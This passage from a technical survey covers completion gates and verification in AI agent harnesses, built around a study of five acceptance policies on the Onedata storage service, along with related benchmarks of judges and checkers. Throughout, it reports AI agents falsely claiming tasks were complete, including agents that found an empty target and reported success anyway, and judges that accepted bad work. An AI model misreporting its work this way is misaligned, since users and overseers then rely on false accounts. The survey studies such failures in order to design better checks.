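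A signature adds little to the completion gate's decision if the harness has just written the receipt and the agent could not alter it. It is more useful when a customer or auditor has to rely on the receipt months later without trusting the operator's logs.

The proposed formats can't replace the invoice receipt on their own. Toraman's has no fields for an exit code or test counts, does not allow extra fields, and stores a digest of the action's parameters instead of the readable command. Farley's can include a digest of associated data, such as a tool's output. A harness could use that field to sign a digest of the full exit-code receipt and store the receipt alongside it. An auditor could then read the command and test counts and confirm that nobody had changed them.

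## Five acceptance policies compared on the same tasks in a live data service

A test result exists as soon as the tests have run, but many services accept a request at once and carry it out later, so a call can return success before anything has changed. Orzechowski and colleagues compared five acceptance policies on such a service. They applied all five to the same recorded runs, so differences between the policies' results can't come from differences in the agents' work.

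### The service, the tasks and the policies

The service was Onedata, which presents independently operated storage sites as a single store. A change at one site takes time to reach the others, even when every call succeeds and every component is healthy. Engineers call this *eventual consistency*, meaning that the copies may differ for a while but agree in the end.

Each agent had one of two tasks. The placement task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The deletion task was to remove a file from every site and confirm that nothing was left. A placement was complete when the file's size at the named site matched the size recorded when the file was written. A deletion was complete when the file's path was gone and no site held any of its data.

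Seven models attempted the tasks: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and five open-weight models from the GLM, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Each model had eight runs per condition, for a total of 56 runs per condition. The agents had five tools, only one of which could change anything, and eight rounds to use them.

The agent had 30 seconds, counted from just before its turn began. A program outside its session read the state of the service every three seconds. In other placement runs, the researchers delayed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds, so no agent could meet the deadline, although its calls still succeeded and the service still looked healthy.

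The five policies differ in the evidence they use:

- **Self-report** accepts the work if the agent says it is complete.
- **Calls and health signals** accepts unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm. It is the closest of the five to an exit-code receipt.
- **Transcript judge** gives Claude Sonnet 5 the agent's tool calls and final answer, but no access to the service.
- **One state read** looks at the service once, when the agent reports.
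- **State until the deadline** accepts if any of the three-second readings satisfies the predicate within the 30 seconds.

No gate operated during these runs. The researchers recorded what happened and then worked out what each policy would have decided.

### Errors on placement and deletion

Without the added delay, 33 placements met the deadline and 23 missed it. On deletion, 40 runs met it and 16 missed it.

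| Policy | Placement: false passes (of 23) | Placement: false blocks (of 33) | Delayed placement: false passes (of 56) | Deletion: false passes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and health signals | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One state read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| State until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-report produced both false positives and false negatives. Agents claimed completion in 45 of the ordinary placement runs, and 21 of those claims (47%) were false. In another nine runs, the file arrived in time but the agent never reported it.

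The policy that checks calls and health signals produced fewer errors on ordinary placements but did worse than self-report under the added delay. The delay did not show up in the signals this policy uses, while some agents did not claim success.

Reading the state once was almost perfect on placement. Its only false pass was probably a file that arrived after the deadline, since the read found it in place. A user who didn't mind waiting a few more seconds would consider that pass correct.

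On deletion, the same policy accepted 9 of the 16 failures, and the study doesn't explain why. Under the study's rule, one satisfactory reading before the deadline is enough for success. The nine reads therefore probably came after the deadline or checked only part of the predicate, for example by looking for the path but not for data left behind at a site. If they checked too little, a more complete read would be needed, rather than more reads of the same kind.

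The zeros in the last row are by construction, because the study uses the fifth policy as the standard for judging the other four. That policy could still accept a bad copy, since the placement predicate compares sizes and would pass a damaged file of the right length. The figures for the other policies measure disagreement with this predicate and this deadline, and a user might reasonably have wanted a different predicate or deadline.

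The best policy depends on how much harm each type of error does. On ordinary placements, the transcript judge made 20 false blocks, while self-report made 21 false passes and 9 false blocks, so the judge was better if a false pass did more than about half the harm of a false block. The judge was better than calls and health signals only if a false pass did more than about 1.4 times the harm of a false block, and better than one state read only if it did more than 20 times the harm.

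### What the agents had read before reporting falsely

In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had already read something back from the service, so asking agents to check before they report may not be enough to prevent false reports.

| What the agent did before its false report | Runs |
|---|---|
| Read the target, found nothing there and reported completion anyway | 6 |
| Took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof of arrival | 5 |
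| Copied the file successfully, but after the deadline | 5 |
| Read the total size of the parent folder instead of the file's size | 4 |
| Read nothing back | 1 |

The five late arrivals deserve less blame than the rest. The original prompt didn't state the 30-second deadline, so these agents missed a condition they had never been told about. Without them, self-report would have 16 false passes in 56 runs instead of 21. (Elsewhere the study counts only four late arrivals among all 23 failures, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

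In nine other cases the agent checked the wrong thing. Sometimes it checked that a folder's total size was above zero, which is true if the folder holds any other file. Sometimes it checked that the service had accepted a transfer job, which can happen before any data has moved. Both readings were accurate, but neither showed whether the task was done. A rule that requires "a check before finishing" would have accepted these reports because it lets the agent choose what to check, whereas the operator's predicate specifies which reading to use.

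The six agents that found nothing and still reported completion may have assumed that the transfer would finish. A reading can also go out of date while the agent works. *CoAgent* (2026), which deals with several agents sharing one system, points out that a value stays in an agent's context as it was first read. The agent keeps using the old value unless the harness makes it read again or notifies it of the change. In every false report on deletion, the agent had also done a read between its delete call and its report.

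### Deadlines and late changes

When state changes late, a check can fail because the work is wrong or because the check came too soon. Orzechowski and colleagues rescored the 56 ordinary placements at several deadlines, and their counts show how much the choice matters:

| Deadline | 10 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s | 35 s | 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in time | 0 | 15 | 24 | 33 | 35 | 36 |
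| Arrived later | 37 | 22 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Never arrived while the researchers watched | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

With a limit of 10 seconds, a gate would have refused every run, including 37 in which the file was on its way. Extending the limit from 30 to 40 seconds would have admitted only three more runs. The other 19 files would never have arrived, because the agent had requested no transfer or had named the wrong target. The comparison between policies had the same result at every deadline from 25 to 40 seconds.

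To set a deadline from this kind of record, an operator can run the task correctly several times, note how long the result takes to appear, and choose a limit that few good results exceed. A limit that is too short causes false blocks. A longer one lets more late results through but makes the gate wait longer for work that the agent never started.

The harness must also decide how often to look. If the agent does the looking, each answer takes up space in its context. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, asked agents to predict the delay instead, so that they could wait once and check once. The agents worked on a simulated server cluster with three operations, which took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. She and colleagues scored each attempt by the number of checks N, the time T at which the operation finished and the time T′ at which the agent confirmed it:

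score = N × exp((T′ − T) / T)

Lower scores are better. For an operation that takes 45 seconds, an agent that waits 60 seconds and checks once scores about 1.4. An agent that checks every three seconds learns the result immediately but scores 15.

Over 12 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them, as the prompt had advised. GPT-5.1's waits were close to the right length from the start. A Qwen model waited 60 seconds each time, which happened to be long enough for all three operations in the simulation but would be too short for an operation that took two minutes.

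A completion gate avoids most of this problem because a program takes the readings, and they never enter the agent's context. In the Onedata study, the program took about 32 readings per ordinary placement. Checking 100 tasks at once every three seconds used about a third of one processor core.

Some harnesses give the agent a similar waiting tool. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that monitor web pages, has one called `wait_for`, which takes a condition in ordinary language and a time limit. The tool watches the page, calls a model when something changes, and reloads the page from time to time in case it has stopped updating. It checks once more after the time limit expires. Without that check, it would miss a change that came just before the limit, and an agent might redo work that had succeeded.

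### The gate in operation

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran the tasks again with the fifth policy actually deciding whether to accept the work. If the first attempt missed the deadline, the harness could wait, call the agent again, or do both, for up to three cycles and about two minutes in total. The missed deadline stayed on the record even if the task later succeeded.

| Outcome of gated runs | Placement (56) | Delayed placement (56) | Deletion (50) |
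|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 56 | 53 | 50 |
| Accepted, then contradicted by a later reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ended unverified | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers planned 56 deletion runs but left out six in which the setup had not produced two copies to delete. None of the 109 accepted placements was contradicted, but the true contradiction rate could still be as high as 3.4%. The later readings used the same predicate, so they could detect a file that had disappeared but not one with the wrong contents.

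With the gate, the first attempt still missed the deadline in 29 of the 56 ordinary placements, compared with 23 in the earlier runs without a gate. All 29 later succeeded, 16 after the harness called the agent again and 13 after it only checked again. All eight of Claude Sonnet 5's first attempts missed the deadline, but seven of those files arrived without further action by the agent. A gate that treats every failed check as the agent's fault, as the simple loop described earlier does, would have called the agent again unnecessarily in all seven cases.

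The recovery figures combine the effect of another try with the effect of better instructions. Some agents had given the service a site's display name instead of its internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health signals stayed normal, but no file moved. When the harness called such an agent again, it also gave the agent the correct identifier.

In a separate comparison, the researchers tested the effect of instructions alone, with no gate in either group. On a single day, they ran 56 placements with the original prompt and 56 with a prompt that added the exact target, the predicate, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until success or timeout.

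| | Original prompt | Prompt with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers sent to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Transfers never requested | 11 | 5 |
| Missed deadlines | 23 | 8 |
| Missed deadlines that the agent reported as complete | 23 | 6 |

False reports fell from 23 to 6, mainly because the agents failed less often. They still claimed success in six of the eight cases where they failed. Telling the agent the condition is an easy improvement whatever the harness does at the end, but it doesn't replace the gate if false passes are harmful. The researchers added this comparison after the main study and changed several parts of the prompt at once. Supplying the exact target explains the drop in wrong-target errors, but the comparison can't show how much of the remaining improvement came from the deadline, the predicate or the instruction to keep checking.

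The gate raised spending on model calls by 5% to 17%. Eight ordinary placements cost 28 cents instead of 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and $1.84 instead of $1.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers had billing data only for these two models, which together accounted for 1 of the 16 recoveries in which the harness called the agent again. The increase may have been larger for Qwen3-Coder and Llama, which needed another call in 6 and 5 of their eight runs, respectively. The figures also leave out the cost of running Onedata.

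These results cover two tasks on one service and one kind of fault, which the researchers applied only to placement. Both tasks have predicates that a program can evaluate with a few reads, and an operator wrote a template for each task. In a pilot, a model given a fixed prompt turned all 112 requests in the study into the correct contract, but those requests came from the same two templates.

### Choosing between retrying and waiting

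After a missed deadline, the harness checked for the cause by testing whether the agent had made a valid request for the right object in time and what the service had done since. Its next step depended on the cause.

| What the records show | Next step |
|---|---|
| No valid request in time | Call the agent again, with the correct target |
| A valid request, but the state has not changed | Wait and read the state again |
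| Signs of both problems | Call the agent again, then wait |
| Too little evidence to tell | Escalate, and read the state once more |

Neither waiting nor calling the agent again would have been enough alone. Orzechowski and colleagues calculated afterwards from the records that a harness that always waited could have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary placements and 39 of the 56 delayed ones, because waiting can't produce a transfer that nobody requested. Choosing between the two actions according to the cause completed 56 and 53. A harness that always called the agent again would have done so needlessly in 13 ordinary and 39 delayed runs. The researchers leave a direct comparison of the three approaches to future work.

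The diagnosis was less reliable than the gate. Under the added delay, the program's answer matched the known cause in all 37 runs where it had enough evidence. But a mismatch was unlikely, because the delay was active in all of those runs and the program was designed to blame the service when a valid request produced no result. In 18 more runs the agent had made no valid request, and the records didn't show that the service was also slow. For the 39 failures without an added delay, one researcher judged the cause without seeing the program's answer and agreed with it in 28 (72%). Most of the disagreements involved failed calls or requests made so late that the agent's delay and the service's overlapped.

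A wrong diagnosis wastes time but can't cause a false pass here, since the gate still tests the state before it accepts anything. It may do more harm when repeating an action has consequences. Copying the same file to the same site twice leaves one file there, while repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examines whether an agent should retry a call that timed out when it doesn't know whether the action took place. It counts a retry as justified if the agent has proof that the first call did nothing, or if the service accepts an *idempotency key*, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and perform it only once.

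Agents don't always reuse the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled a second, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family, Sol and Terra, made no such errors. A harness can avoid the risk by attaching the original key to every retry instead of leaving that to the agent.

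Longer jobs offer more choices than these two. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests a main agent that delegates work and receives the results late. The agent may have to wait, cancel a slow task, reassign it or work on something else, without losing finished work. An old result can also arrive after a newer one has taken effect, and the agent must then recognise the order and leave the newer state alone. A gate can likewise act on outdated state if it accepts a delayed reading without checking when the service produced it.

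### Why this judge refused good work while others accepted bad work

The transcript judge in the Onedata study accepted no failed runs without the added delay and only one with it. A judge can avoid false passes by refusing every run, as this one did on deletion, where it refused all 16 failures and all 40 successes. The result therefore may not contradict Advani, whose judges could barely separate false successes from real ones and tended to trust confident language.

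The judge's false passes therefore have to be read together with its false blocks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, recommends subtracting the share of matching sound runs that the judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags. The Onedata runs are not matched in this way, but the subtraction is still informative. On placement, the judge refused 100% of failures and 61% of successes, a difference of 39 percentage points. On deletion, the difference was zero. The judge could tell good placements from bad ones to some extent, and all 13 that it accepted were right, but it had no false passes mostly because it refused so many runs.

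Mohammadi's experiment shows that a judge can go from flagging correct runs to missing faulty ones when the model, what it sees or its instructions change. The experiment used 400 runs at a simulated customer-service desk: 100 correct ones and 300 with one deliberate fault each. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the customer's request and the agent's reply, flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of them and caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but it still missed most invented promises in the reply. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its results fell between the other two, so both the view and the instructions mattered. A smaller Llama model that saw every step and was told to check each one flagged all 100 correct runs.

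Changing the judge model can also reverse which error is more common, even with the same runs and judging methods. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 931 recorded runs of agents operating phone apps, each labelled by people, and examines the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 such cases were successes that it rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that it accepted. The Qwen judge often overlooked a condition in the request, such as the "nearest" car park, or accepted a task that was only partly finished. GPT-5-mini relied too much on the last screenshot, failed to recognise unusual forms of success, or missed changes that no screenshot showed.

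Many of the false blocks on Onedata may have occurred because the transcript lacked a final reading of the state. No file arrived within the first 10 seconds, so an agent that checked early would have found nothing at the target. If the file arrived later and the agent didn't check again, the transcript contained a request and an empty target, and a careful reader would reject the work. For deletions, the judge needed evidence that no site held any data, which the agent may never have collected. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes the general problem that the evidence for a correct verdict is often in state missing from the transcript.

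The same idea may help explain why this judge rarely accepted a false report. Many of the false reports on Onedata came after tool output that contradicted them, such as a reading of zero bytes at the target, so a judge could catch them by comparing the two. In Advani's customer-service runs, a failure might instead be a missing action or a wrong detail among many successful calls, with no tool output that exposed it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

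The studies also differed in the answers they allowed. Advani's prompts required "true" or "false" with a confidence score, so a judge that lacked evidence had to guess. Orzechowski and colleagues allowed for an undetermined result, and 44 of the judge's 56 deletion verdicts were recorded as undetermined. Some of these may have come from a fault in the set-up, because the study also records an answer as undetermined if the program can't read its format. On placement, eight answers were unreadable, four of them for successful runs. Even if the judge had accepted those four, it would have refused 16 of 33 good placements. The study gives no such breakdown for deletion, so the refusal of all 40 good runs is weaker evidence about the judge's reasoning.

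Urging caution doesn't help a judge that can't distinguish runs where the agent did the work from runs where it only claimed to. One of Advani's prompts warned that agents sometimes make such false claims, and the judges still did little better than guessing. The two studies also used different models, and Advani tested how well judges ranked runs by suspicion, while Orzechowski and colleagues counted yes-or-no decisions. The findings are compatible if such judges often lack the evidence they need, and the model, the prompt and the permitted answers then determine whether they err by accepting or by refusing.

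An undetermined verdict from a judge could be useful if the harness responded by checking the service instead of blocking the work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to do this themselves. The judges could search the web, query files and databases, or inspect office documents in a restored copy of the state that the agent had left. Across 155 tasks, their average F1 score was 0.13 higher than that of judges that only read the record. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's acceptances that were right with the share of good results it accepted. Even with the tools, the average was only 0.72. A judge with access still has to decide what to check, and it can choose badly, as did the agents on Onedata that read a folder's total size.

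## Experiments that move the decision from the agent to the harness

On Onedata, many agents had contrary evidence in their context and still reported success. A harness can respond by showing the agent that evidence more clearly or by taking the decision away from the agent. Experiments from 2026 compare these two approaches and also test cases where no operator has defined a predicate and a model has to devise the check.

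### Showing the evidence and enforcing it

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In its example, a company investigates a report of a software vulnerability only if the report has a description and either a severity rating with an advisory that a curator has reviewed or a link to a published advisory. If the agent finds that the curator's review is missing, it may accept the report anyway or settle for a weaker conclusion without checking whether the link exists.

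Before the agent looks at any evidence, the harness fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. A program separate from the agent records the result of every check in a ledger. The program rejects any conclusion the agent proposes unless the recorded results complete one of the combinations that justify it.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records, including clinical trial registrations and drug recalls. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points if the records supported them. The agent ran on the model Qwen2.5-32B and could make up to 20 tool requests. The researchers gave it more information in stages and then added the gate.

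| What the agent had | Unsupported conclusions (share of tasks) | Answered (share of answerable tasks) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and its tools | 13.0% | 59.0% | 17.9 |
| Also an instruction to verify | 19.9% | 49.6% | 10.0 |
| Also a list of the possible checks | 22.3% | 89.9% | 26.9 |
| Also the combinations that justify each conclusion | 22.3% | 98.5% | 32.7 |
| Also its own ledger | 26.7% | 99.0% | 38.0 |
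| The gate | 0% | 99.0% | 30.1 |
| The gate, with directions to the next useful check | 0% | 100% | 45.5 |
| The same, and the harness runs any useful checks left over | 0% | 100% | 59.2 |

Unsupported conclusions doubled as the agent was given more information. Part of the rise probably comes from the agent answering more often, since at first it gave no conclusion on 41% of the tasks that had one. Answering more often can't explain all of it, because the bare instruction to verify increased unsupported conclusions even though the agent answered fewer tasks. With full information, the agent also reported 67 conclusions that its own ledger ruled out, because every combination of checks that could have justified them included a failed one.

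The gate did not reduce the share of tasks answered, because the program reports the strongest conclusion that the ledger supports if the agent finishes without an accepted one. But the answers became weaker, and the mean score fell from 38.0 to 30.1, because agents stopped before they had gathered the evidence for stronger conclusions. Directing agents to the next useful check more than made up for this loss. When the harness also ran the remaining checks, the score reached 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that a script could do the checking without an agent if the location of every field is known and the checks are exact.

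The gate's 0% follows from the design, because the gate applied the same rules the researchers used for scoring. The experiment is better evidence about the agent, which often broke rules it could see. Two other models with full information, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reached unsupported conclusions on 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. All these models are fairly small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current ones.

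Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found a similar pattern in a different job in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their agent worked through a purchasing project as a simulated user asked for one step after another. The agent had to perform each step once, after its prerequisites, and repeat it only if the user ordered a redo. A step counted as done only if the agent's reply contained the step's completion code and the current work order number, so a claim in ordinary prose was not enough.

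In one run, the agent had already completed a step about delivery insurance when the user mentioned it again, giving a new work order number but not asking for the step to be repeated. An agent with only the transcript repeated the step. An agent with an accurate checklist also repeated it, even after remarking that the checklist marked it as done.

With Qwen3-235B and no extra reasoning before each reply, 38% of projects succeeded from the transcript alone and 55% with the checklist. The rate rose to 84% when the harness gave the agent a statement each turn of what the state implied, for example that a step was already done or could not yet be done. It reached 98% when the harness also blocked steps that broke the rules. The agent contributed little to the 98%, since a simple program that tried every requested step, with no memory of the project, scored 99% when the harness blocked the same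 kinds of steps.

An agent that had to write its own status list did better than one that received an accurate list, so having the right information was not the main difficulty. Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps enough that enforcement no longer did significantly better than clear directions. A stronger agent may therefore gain less from a gate of this kind.

### When the harness enforces a mistake

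An enforced gate can block correct steps if the state it enforces is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' harness, a model compiled the list of steps and their order from the user's instructions. If the model adds a dependency that the user never stated, or misses an instruction to redo a finished step, the gate will refuse a step that the agent is right to perform. If the harness only showed the agent the faulty list, without enforcing it, the agent could still follow the user's instructions.

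Results on two other benchmarks show when enforcement helps. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the gate compiled its rules from the airline's policy and refused actions that broke them. This raised the success rate of a model with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a model with 35 billion parameters, which rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, an agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to do something it was told about earlier. When a model judged whether that time had come and the gate enforced its judgement, the smaller agent did worse than with only the transcript. Showing the agent its record worked at least as well as either form of gate.

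A gate therefore helps most when agents often fail in ways that a program can detect from the recorded state. If a model has to interpret the situation first, the gate also enforces that model's mistakes.

Khosravi and Huo measured this effect by replacing some exact checks with a model's judgement of a text. On 240 tasks, the agent without a gate reached unsupported conclusions in 4.2% of cases. The gate alone reduced this to 1.7%, but adding directions to further checks raised it to 4.6%. The directions nearly doubled the number of judgements entered in the ledger, from 151 to 298, and about one in ten of those was wrong. Requiring a second, matching judgement cut the rate to 0.8%, but it also slightly lowered the score and added 1.2 model calls per task.

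The rules a harness enforces can also be wrong. In another experiment, Khosravi and Huo took rules that a model had derived from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results, applied them to 600 trial registrations and compared the conclusions with an independent tracker's. An agent that saw the rules and its ledger but had no gate reached no unsupported conclusions, while a harness that enforced the rules and ran the remaining checks itself reached them in 3.2% of cases. The rules left out deadline extensions for sponsors who had filed certain certificates, and in a set of 1,999 registrations, 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved such a certificate. The harness also reached more of the correct strong conclusions, scoring 47.7 against the agent's 31.2. The agent seems to have avoided the faulty rule mainly by stopping at weaker conclusions.

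### Who decides that the run should stop

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that 13 of the 17 agent frameworks they examined relied on a signal from the model to decide when to stop. To test how reliable such signals are, they had agents on tau2-bench's telecom tasks end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: needs information, ready to act, acted but not finished, or task complete. They then compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated phone system.

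Four of the eleven models that attempted every task usually left the tag out. GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at 87.3% of the points after completion but at only 11.5% of the mid-task points. Most mid-task errors were tags for an earlier stage, and a minority were tags for completion.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. After the researchers removed formatting that their parser could not read, its mid-task tags were all correct, but it reported completion at only 48.1% of the points where the benchmark counted the task as complete. A harness that waited for the completion tag would keep the agent working after the job was done. Some of these cases are open to interpretation, because Astra never reported completion after handing a customer over to a human and tended to wait for the customer to confirm that a repair had worked.

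An agent's report could also change when the state of the task did not. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed for the next step and told the agent that another system would handle that step. The step was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, but a user waiting for the result could easily take it to mean that the step was done.

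Wang and colleagues then replayed 336 recorded runs under two stop rules. Under the first, the model's tag determined when a run ended, and a reply without the required tag also ended it. Under the second, the harness worked out the stage from the state of the environment. The first rule produced 114 correct endings and the second produced 164.

Very little of this difference came from false claims of success. The tags cut 70 runs short, 62 because a tag was missing and 8 because the model claimed completion too early. A harness that asked for the missing tag, instead of ending the run, might have recovered some of the 62. In a separate test with simpler cases, where the agent still needed information from the user, a direct question about the stage got the right answer 98% of the time. The same question did not correct a false "completed", and the agent repeated its claim in all 820 attempts.

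The replay could not show how agents would respond to a new rule, so the researchers also ran eight models on 12 scripted two-step tasks, with 576 runs per condition. A run counted as stalled if the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add.

| What ended the run | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The model's tag, or its absence | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% |
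| The harness, from the state of the task | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| The harness, with one change to its message | 81.1% | 18.6% |

When the agent stopped to talk before completing the task, the harness sent it a message telling it to continue. A revised version of the message also allowed the agent to use default values for missing information. The simulated user already gave this permission under the other two rules, and adding it to the message doubled the number of completed tasks. The harness detected that the task was unfinished in both versions, but in the first the agent often had no way to proceed.

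Without the change, moving the decision to the harness would have appeared to have no effect. The higher figure doesn't isolate the effect of the move either, because the harness-owned version also changed who told the agent to continue. The permission may also be unsuitable outside a test, since a user who wants to choose the time of a meeting would rather have the agent stop and ask than pick a default and finish.

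The comparison between the first two rows has a similar limit, because only the agents in the first condition had instructions about tags. The effect varied greatly between models. A small Qwen model completed 2 of 72 tasks when a missing tag could end the run and 51 of 72 when the harness looked only for tool calls. Another Qwen model completed 50 with the tags and 32 without.

### A checker that sees only the task and the machine

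In these stop-rule experiments, the harness already had a description of a finished task. Often, a harness has only the user's request. One option is to give that request to a second model and have it inspect the result.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds such a checker into a harness for agents that use desktop software. When the agent proposes to finish, the harness starts a fresh model that receives the user's request and can read files, run commands and query web pages. This checker never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, and the harness blocks the checker's editing tools. The checker has to find the file or application data that the user asked the agent to change, and it may not accept as proof a separate file that the agent created. If it rejects the work, it names the fault and the agent tries again, for up to three rounds.

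In one example, the agent had to import events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14 events, but the calendar's storage held only 8, so the checker rejected the work. A transcript judge that read only the agent's account might have missed the shortfall.

The researchers tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks. The agent proposed to finish 105 of them. These were the checker's final verdicts:

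| | Checker passed the work | Checker refused the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully correct result (29)** | 28 | 1 |
| **Result with at least one fault (76)** | 68 | 8 |

The false-block rate was therefore about 3%, but the false-pass rate was about 89%. Of all the results the checker judged, 72% had a fault, compared with 71% of those it passed, so a pass gave the harness almost no information. The benchmark counts a task as a success only if every part is correct, so many of the faulty results were partly right.

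The checker did more good by sending work back. It returned 28 tasks to the agent at least once, and 6 of them ended as full successes. The counts cover only the final verdicts, so some of those six may already have been correct when the checker first refused them. Removing the checker lowered the success rate from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks, and the average score for partly correct work from 61.6% to 57.5%.

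Yang and colleagues examined all 79 tasks that fell short of full success. In 38, the main cause was a wrong value or a misread instruction. A checker that reads the same sources in the same way is likely to make the same mistake and confirm the wrong answer. Hiding the agent's account protects the checker from persuasion, but it doesn't make the two models' errors independent. In another 14 tasks, the checker missed a fault it should have been able to detect, such as a result saved in the wrong place.

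The checker could sometimes catch a wrong value when the machine contained evidence against it. In a task with 40 sales leads, the agent took one lead's status from an old record. The checker found a mismatch with the source material and rejected the work, and the agent then corrected the status from a newer email. An operator who knows which source takes precedence could put that rule in the predicate, so the check would not depend on a model detecting the conflict.

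### Checks that agents write as programs

An agent can also turn the user's request into a checking program, which the harness then runs on each attempt. This makes the conditions explicit and lets someone inspect them before use. In VerifierBench, however, the programs that models wrote often rejected correct work, which is the opposite weakness to that of StateAct's checker.

Yin and colleagues first compared the 19 models in Pi, a harness for coding agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined result, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of wrong ones. If 60% of an agent's work is right, about 5% of the results accepted by a check with these rates would be wrong, compared with 40% of all results. A refusal is much less reliable than a pass, because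 about a third of the results that the check does not accept would be correct.

The programs did best when they only had to compare an agent's tool calls with the required ones. Averaged over the models, they accepted 79.2% of correct solutions on those tasks, but only 40.2% on software repairs and 27.7% on tasks that required a particular state or series of interactions. Some tasks in the last group need desired-state checks, which would be the most useful kind for a harness.

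Other programs made mistakes like the missing query in the banking task. In one shopping task, a program used a list of keywords to search for three office items. The list did not include "headphones", so the program found only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. In a software task, two programs prohibited changes to a folder that the agent was allowed to edit, and each rejected all four correct repairs.

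The harness in which a model writes a check can also affect whether the check works. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program to check the same product exchange in each of two harnesses. In Claude Code, the model carried out the exchange in the test environment and used the resulting state as the standard. That program accepted all nine correct solutions. In Pi, the program relied on replaying the exchange, which the model had never managed to run while writing the program, and it accepted none of the nine. Both programs rejected all eight wrong solutions, so testing them only on wrong solutions would not have shown the difference.

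Pi did better in another case, which involved cancelling a booking. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that required the original text of each tool call to be in JSON, a common data format. The model had tested the program only with calls the environment had already converted, so it missed the problem. That program accepted none of the seven correct solutions, while the one the model wrote in Pi accepted all seven. Again, both rejected every wrong solution.

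Overall scores also rose or fell when the harness changed. Yin and colleagues scored each model by adding the percentages of correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, then subtracting 100. A program that always gave the same verdict would score 0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Claude Code, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 in Pi to 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses differed in their instructions, tools and reasoning settings, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

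The opposite errors in StateAct and VerifierBench may come from the form of the check. Someone who writes a checking program must set exact conditions in advance. A model that inspects finished work can adapt to an unexpected but valid result, but it can also accept the agent's misreading of the task. The wrong work also differed, because Yin and colleagues built most of their wrong solutions deliberately, while StateAct's checker judged mistakes that a strong model made while trying to succeed. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

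More reasoning did not reduce the number of wrong solutions accepted. When GPT-6 Astra wrote checks for tool calls in Pi with high instead of low reasoning effort, the programs accepted 63 more correct solutions. They also accepted 128 wrong ones that the low-effort programs had rejected, and rejected only three wrong ones that those programs had accepted.

High effort also left fewer runs for testing. On state and code tasks, a model could run code in the task environment up to 20 times while writing its check. In Pi, Astra used all 20 runs on 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 tasks from tau2-bench, it had no runs left before it first wrote the check. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend reserving some runs for testing the finished check, and distinguishing in the records between tests that could not run and tests that failed.

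## What completion gates gain and cost on coding benchmarks

A completion gate can also check nothing and just send the agent a message telling it to look again. This requires no predicate or second model. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such messages on coding tasks, along with other ways of verifying an agent's work.

They compared 17 designs across seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They chose a mix of easy and hard tasks, 31 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. They planned three runs of each task for every model and design. Without any of the designs, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

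### Four places to step in

The designs step in at four points in a run:

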